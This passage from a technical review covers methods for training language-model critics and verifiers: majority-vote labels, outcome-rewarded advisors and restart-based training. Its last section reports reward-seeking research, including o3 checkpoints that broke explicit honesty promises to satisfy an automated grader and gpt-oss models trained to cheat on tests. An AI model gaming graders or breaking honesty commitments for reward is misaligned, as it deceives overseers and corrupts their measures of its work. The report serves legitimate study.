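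The finished model could improve its proofs over several rounds of self-review, as measured by the researchers' own verifier. The competition results are stronger evidence because human experts graded them. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. It started with 64 proofs per problem and could write 512 more in each of up to 16 rounds, so these scores reflect a very large search as well as a good verifier.

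### Majority votes as labels

Without gold answers or human graders, a training program can sample many answers to a problem from the solver, treat the most common one (the majority vote) as correct, and reward every solution that agrees with it.

Rewarding solutions that match the majority vote can work even when the vote is wrong. Suppose ten attempts at the pencil problem give 58 twice, and the correct 53 and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 58, so the program wrongly rewards two solutions and wrongly denies the 53 a reward. It correctly withholds the reward from the other seven, so seven of the ten reward decisions are correct.

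Training then makes 58 more common. Once the solver answers 58 nine times and 53 once, the vote is still wrong, and now all ten rewards are wrong too. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, call this the consensus trap. When they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with majority-vote rewards, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95 to about 80 percent, while the vote stayed right on only about 70 percent of problems.

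CoVerRL adds a critic, played by the same model, and trains both roles together:

1. The solver writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The critic checks up to eight solutions with that answer. Unless it approves more than half of them, the program drops the problem from that round of training.
3. The program rewards the critic for approving solutions with the most common answer and for rejecting a solution with the rarest one, using equal numbers of each.
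4. Whenever the critic finds a fault, the solver writes six revisions. The program rewards those that reach the most common answer.
5. The program updates the model on all three tasks: solving, checking and revising.

If the vote is usually right, the critic can learn to recognize sound reasoning and then reject some popular wrong answers. The same procedure would teach it to approve errors if the vote were usually wrong. Pan and colleagues trained on problems where the vote was initially right about three quarters of the time.

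Gold answers served only to measure the results, averaged here over three sets of maths problems and one of science questions:

| Accuracy, percent, first answer → after revision | Before training | Majority-vote rewards | CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.4 → 27.1 | 33.1 → 33.0 | 36.9 → 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.8 → 22.0 | 30.0 → 29.4 | 33.2 → 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 → 28.5 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 43.8 → 45.8 |

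Revision adds about 2 points after training with CoVerRL and nothing after training on votes alone. Most of CoVerRL's lead comes from better first answers.

Some of that lead depends on a setting that allows larger changes in each training update. Pan and colleagues used it for CoVerRL but not for the majority-vote method, which collapsed with it. Without that setting, CoVerRL's lead after revision on Qwen3-1.7B shrinks from 5.7 points to about 1.7.

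The critic improved a lot but was still lenient. On AIME problems, which Qwen3-1.7B rarely gets right, the critic accepted about 90 percent of the model's wrong answers before training and roughly half afterwards, judging from the published figures. Balancing right and wrong examples in step 3 may also be essential. When Pan and colleagues combined majority votes with an earlier method without this balance, the critic learned to reject nearly everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45 percent to almost zero.

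### Rewarding advice by what happens next

A critic that finds real errors may still give advice the solver can't use. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding the critic only if the agent it advises succeeds. During training, the researchers pause an agent at a random step, have the critic write 16 pieces of advice and let the agent continue once from each. The critic learns from which continuations succeed, while the agent doesn't change.

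The method needs outcome labels in training: gold answers for MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and a success signal from the program that runs ALFWorld, a household text game. It needs no labels for individual steps and no model critiques to copy. In use, the agent has no labels and decides when to ask for advice, up to three times.

The trained critic is a copy of Qwen3-4B, a small model. The table compares it with untrained critics.

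| Success, percent | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Untrained Kimi K3 | Trained Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on MuSiQue | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld | 23.8 | 20.2 | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| Kimi K3 on MuSiQue | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

Kimi K3, a much larger model, did worse with advice from a copy of itself but improved with advice from the small trained critic, which had never been trained with Kimi K3.

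Training the Qwen agent directly worked about as well as training a critic for it, reaching 49.7 percent on MuSiQue without a critic. A new critic trained to advise the trained agent raised its success rate to 63.6 percent, so the gains from the two kinds of training can be combined. These comparisons don't include a vote among repeated runs using the same compute.

Advice sometimes hurt performance, and its timing mattered. One of the trained critics lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success on a set of web-search questions from 48.8 to 44.5 percent. In a separate MuSiQue test that gave one piece of advice at a fixed step, Qwen3-4B scored 17.8 percent when the advice came at step 3 and 30.9 percent at step 4.

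The reward also doesn't distinguish advice from answers. On a self-contained maths problem, a critic could earn the highest reward by solving it and telling the agent what to write. Polezhaev and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for tasks in which the agent has to gather information or act.

### Restarting from an error during training

Ordinary reinforcement learning penalizes every step of a failed solution equally, including the correct steps before the error. Samanta and colleagues, who also developed Thought-ICS, use restarts to target the penalty more precisely. When a solution fails, the solver identifies the first wrong step, backtracks and generates four new continuations. Training then applies only to these continuations. Because all four start from the same point, any difference in their results must come from the new steps.

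This training requires gold answers or program tests to identify failed solutions and reward the continuations, but it doesn't require step labels. The solver only has to find an error in a solution already identified as wrong, so it avoids the detection problem that limited Thought-ICS.

On programming problems, training with these restarts reached the same pass rate two to three times as fast as ordinary reinforcement learning, while restarts from random steps gave no advantage. Training and evaluation used the same problems but different tests, so the speedup measures how quickly the model learned those problems.

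The results on other subjects are harder to interpret. After training on 400 olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-14B scored 25.5 percent on olympiad problems, slightly down from 26.0 percent before training. But it scored 45.5 percent on physics questions, compared with 26.9 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. The physics score varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 11.8 points). A gain in physics without one in olympiad maths suggests that the model may have learned something general, such as how to present its answers, more than how to avoid particular errors.

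*ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to intervene before an attempt fails. During training, the critic scores each of the agent's steps from 0 to 10, and the agent redoes any step that scores 3 or less. The final reward still depends on whether the task succeeds, so this method needs outcome labels too. Across five sets of search questions, it averaged 37.3 percent accuracy, compared with 33.5 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. A version that made the agent redo steps more often averaged only 31.1 percent, so redoing too many steps can evidently do harm in training as well as in use.

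Both methods use a critic to train a better solver, which then works through new problems without a critic or restarts.

### Learning to please the critic

A solver that trains on a critic's grades learns to produce whatever earns high grades. If the critic accepts confident arguments that contain a subtle gap, training can make such arguments more common. Training therefore changes the solver, unlike the loop in which a wrong answer eventually gets past the critic by chance.

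A solver that optimizes for a high grade behaves the same as one that optimizes for doing the task well, as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

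They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that had no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Promise broken, percent | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40 | 24 |
| Later version of o3 | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The later version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading ones that described a grader that rewards finishing the task, so it may already have assumed such a grader. It often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning. The later versions also sided more with the grader on coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, although the trend varied between tests.

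Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. The unmodified model shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 points, and these versions shifted by an average of 86.

These graders were automated scoring programs, and the o3 models were intermediate versions, so the results don't show how often a solver in a critic pipeline would behave this way. The risk also depends on whether the solver is trained. Polezhaev and colleagues train only the critic, so their agent can't learn to exploit it. DeepSeekMath-V2's solver could learn to exploit its verifier, which supplies its reward. A higher score from that verifier might therefore mean that the proofs are better or only that they are more persuasive. Mathematicians, who could tell which was the case, graded the proofs it wrote for competition problems.
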